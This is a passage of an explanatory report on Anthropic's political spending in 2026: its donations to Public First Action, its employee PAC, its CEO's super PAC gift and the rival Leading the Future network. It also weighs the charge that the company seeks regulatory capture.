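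A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may advocate on policy and take part in elections, as long as elections are not its main activity. It can accept donations of any size and does not have to name its donors. The public knows about the $40 million because Anthropic announced it.

Federal law caps campaign contributions to candidates and requires their disclosure to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Companies can't give their own money to federal candidates, but they can set up a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary contributions from employees. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but it can't give them money or plan its advertising with them.

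| Payment | Limit | What the public can see | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | None | Quarterly total, subjects, agencies contacted | $3.53 million, January to June 2026 |
| Donation to a 501(c)(4) | None | Nothing, unless someone chooses to disclose it | $40 million to Public First Action |
| Contributions through a company PAC | $5,000 per employee a year | Donors and recipients | $198,250 from AnthroPAC to candidates |
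| Donation to a super PAC | None | Donors and election spending | $1 million from Amodei |

Federal contractors, unlike most companies, may not give to super PACs. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* pointed out that Anthropic's Pentagon agreement made it a contractor, so the law barred it from contributing to "any political party, committee, or candidate for Federal office." Contractors' employees may still give their own money.

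### Whether the $40 million was election money

Many press accounts treated Anthropic's $20 million donation as election money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported in February that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates". The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) made the same claim.

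In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were only for the group's public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

The February announcement by Anthropic (2026) contains no such restriction, and it doesn't say that the money would go to candidates. In it, Anthropic describes Public First Action as a new group that would educate the public, promote safeguards and work with politicians of both parties, and complains of the "vast resources" flowing to opposing political organizations. Reuters went further than the text, but its reading was natural because the group was already backing candidates, including Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee.

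The restriction became widely known in April through Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Some later accounts did not reflect it. In September, Earle (2026) called Public First Action a super PAC in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. That month, the Campaign Legal Center included Anthropic among AI donors who had together given over $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates".

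The confusion is understandable, because Public First Action does pay for elections. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in November 2025, and it has three linked super PACs. The data in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* show how much it had sent them by 30 September 2026:

- $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats
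- $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans
- $1 million to Public First, which works with both parties

Public First Action could have made these transfers, which total about $24.3 million, without using Anthropic's money. Before the July gift, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. That left about $60 million from other donors.

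Anthropic's account is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it. Public First Action does not have to name its other donors, and its spokesperson did not tell Transformer what share of its money could go to elections. The terms of Anthropic's gifts are not public either, so it's unclear how they apply to an ad that praises a member of Congress without asking anyone to vote. Earle reports that the group spent roughly $100,000 on an ad about Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat.

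A restricted gift can also help a campaign indirectly. If Anthropic's money pays for policy staff and public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other money on candidates. How much more depends on what the group would have done without Anthropic's money. It had other work to fund, including a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards, described by Baeza Garcia (2026) in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

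Anthropic did not explain the restriction in either announcement. The ban on contributions by federal contractors is a likely reason, since an unrestricted gift that ended up in a super PAC could have exposed the company to a complaint.

### AnthroPAC

Anthropic registered a political action committee, AnthroPAC, on 3 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* instead describes the $5,000 as a limit per candidate. The donor records fit an annual limit on each employee, because dozens of employees gave AnthroPAC exactly $5,000. All seven of the company's in-house lobbyists contributed, for a total of $12,000.

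The committee had raised $403,937 by 14 October, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC*. That is about 1 percent of what the company gave Public First Action. It split its gifts to candidates almost evenly between the parties, giving $104,000 to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. It also gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees that run House and Senate campaigns.

Many of the recipients are connected to Anthropic's lobbying. A total of $23,000 went to nine who sponsored or championed bills listed in the April to June report: Brian Mast, Jim Banks, Michael Baumgartner, Pete Ricketts, Tom Cotton, Chris Coons, Jack Reed, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, received $3,500. Patty Murray, the former employer of Anthropic's lobbyist Benjamin Merkel, also received $3,500. Derek Tran, whose office Justin Maturo left in January, received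 $1,500.

Gifts like these are normal for a company PAC and reveal little about the company's position on a bill. Lobbyists most need to see the legislators who write AI bills, whether they want to support a bill or change it. Kirsten Gillibrand, whose bill on military AI comes closest to Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance, received nothing. That may mean little, because she doesn't face re-election until 2030.

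Anthropic is also preparing for the next presidential election. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* that the company wants to explain AI, and the case for governing it, to serious candidates in both parties. Talking to candidates who hold no federal office would not count as a lobbying contact, because they are not covered officials.

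### Amodei's $1 million

Dario Amodei personally gave the super PAC Public First $1 million in May, with no restriction on using it in elections, including for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Five other Anthropic employees gave the same committee about $2.15 million.

The six accounted for 93 percent of the $3.41 million in receipts that Public First reported for April to June in its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). The committee passed on nearly all of that sum within the quarter, including $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC on 12 June.

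Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting Alex Bores, according to Transformer. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat that month. Because the committees pool their money, nobody can trace Amodei's donations to a particular ad, but some of the money from Anthropic's staff almost certainly went into that race. As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic itself did not spend money on the election, but its chief executive and several of its researchers did.

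### Leading the Future

The main network on the other side, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. It had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million in 50 races by early December, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The super PACs linked to Public First Action had spent about $26.4 million.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. The network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and finished the election with just over $20 million left. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for the network's policies. In November,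 the network lost its largest general-election bet, a Senate race in South Carolina.

Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. That may explain why NOTUS reported a larger sum, $125 million, for the network and its affiliated nonprofits in the second half of 2025 alone. In May, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that two of the network's super PACs used shell companies to hide how they were spending their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

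### The charge that regulation would hinder competitors

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Earle reports that some members of Congress also suspect AI companies of using safety to control the market.

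The critics have interests too, though Sacks's don't make his argument wrong. He backs Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that planned to score legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The argument is strongest for rules with a fixed cost. If every AI developer had to buy a $10 million safety evaluation, a company with $50 million in annual revenue would have to spend a fifth of that revenue on it. Anthropic took in $10 million in revenue about every two hours from April to June.

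Anthropic proposes exempting smaller companies. In February, for example, it said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. An exemption would protect most start-ups, though it would help less if a company was growing toward the threshold. The costs would fall mainly on rivals that can afford them, such as OpenAI and Google. Anthropic keeps its model weights private, and rules on halting a dangerous model could also be harder on developers that publish theirs, because they can't recall the copies.

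Some of the measures Anthropic lobbied on would mostly burden other companies, and some would burden Anthropic as well.

| Measure | Burden on other companies | Burden on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security acts | Falls on chip and toolmaking companies and Chinese AI developers | Little |
| AI diffusion rule | Falls mainly on chip sellers and their foreign customers | Licenses to export the weights of its best models |
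| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Falls on AI companies that supply the Pentagon | The same duties, if the Pentagon readmits it |
| GUARD Act | Falls on all chatbot companies, especially those offering companions | Age checks for Claude |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Falls on large employers | Reports on its own staff, and perhaps bad publicity |

The chip bills fit Lewis's argument best. Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren to support a ban on sending powerful Nvidia chips to China, according to Digital Journal. But the bills would hinder Chinese competitors, and that would help OpenAI and Google too, so Anthropic gains no obvious advantage over either company.

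Gillibrand's bill would spare Anthropic while burdening its American rivals, but only as long as the Pentagon excludes the company. The bills on children and jobs barely support the capture theory, since they would cost Anthropic money and give it no clear advantage over other large AI companies.

Anthropic may also have opposed some of these bills. If it lobbied on the GUARD Act to remove the bill's age checks, for example, it would have been protecting itself from regulation rather than using regulation against others.

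### The charge that Anthropic asks for too little

Safety advocates make nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. They consider the bill that leaked in October weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the bill is better evidence for their complaint than any subject line is for his. If evaluators can certify themselves, rivals can comply cheaply, and a company trying to burden its competitors would have little reason to propose such a rule.

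Both complaints can still be partly right. Weak rules that replace stricter state laws would benefit all the leading developers, including Anthropic, even if they did not hold back its rivals. That is a different kind of capture from the one Lewis describes.

Anthropic has publicly called for stronger rules than the draft contains. In February it listed opposition to overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" as a priority it shared with Public First Action. In July it said transparency alone was no longer enough and called for outside evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It described its policy framework as the strongest from any frontier lab or policymaker. The draft does include a way to block models, but the conditions are so demanding that the advocates have a fair point.

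Some of Anthropic's staff may want more AI regulation than the company does. Its employees gave $263,000 to Bores' campaign and $202,199 to that of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. The leaked draft would override both men's laws. But the employees may have donated for other reasons, and they may also think a good federal law should replace state ones.

### Anthropic's defense

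Anthropic denies that its policies are for its own benefit. It argued in February that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It also said it did not want "to sit on the sidelines" while its opponents spent heavily.

The last point was reasonable at the time, because Leading the Future had entered the year with $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS, while Public First Action was less than three months old. But that point doesn't explain why the policies Anthropic chose are the right ones. The poll doesn't either, because people who want more regulation may disagree about what kind.

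The argument about scrutiny is true but doesn't rule out self-interest. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results. A law requiring every frontier developer to do so would add to the scrutiny of Anthropic, but it would cost more for a rival that had to start from nothing. The same law could also make AI safer, so Anthropic could sincerely support it while also benefiting from it.

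Anthropic risked its Pentagon agreement rather than drop its last two limits on the use of Claude, which is some evidence that it will accept losses for its principles. But that decision concerned its own product and doesn't establish why the company wants Congress to regulate others.

The subject lines in the lobbying reports can't show the company's motive. Support for a rule that would burden Anthropic more than its competitors would be much better evidence of motive. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, isn't such a rule because it applies to other large developers too.

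Publicly supporting a broad federal power to block models might be strong evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, since the company has more reason than most of its rivals to fear how this administration would use that power. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because the company could be protecting its profits or guarding against another act of political retaliation.
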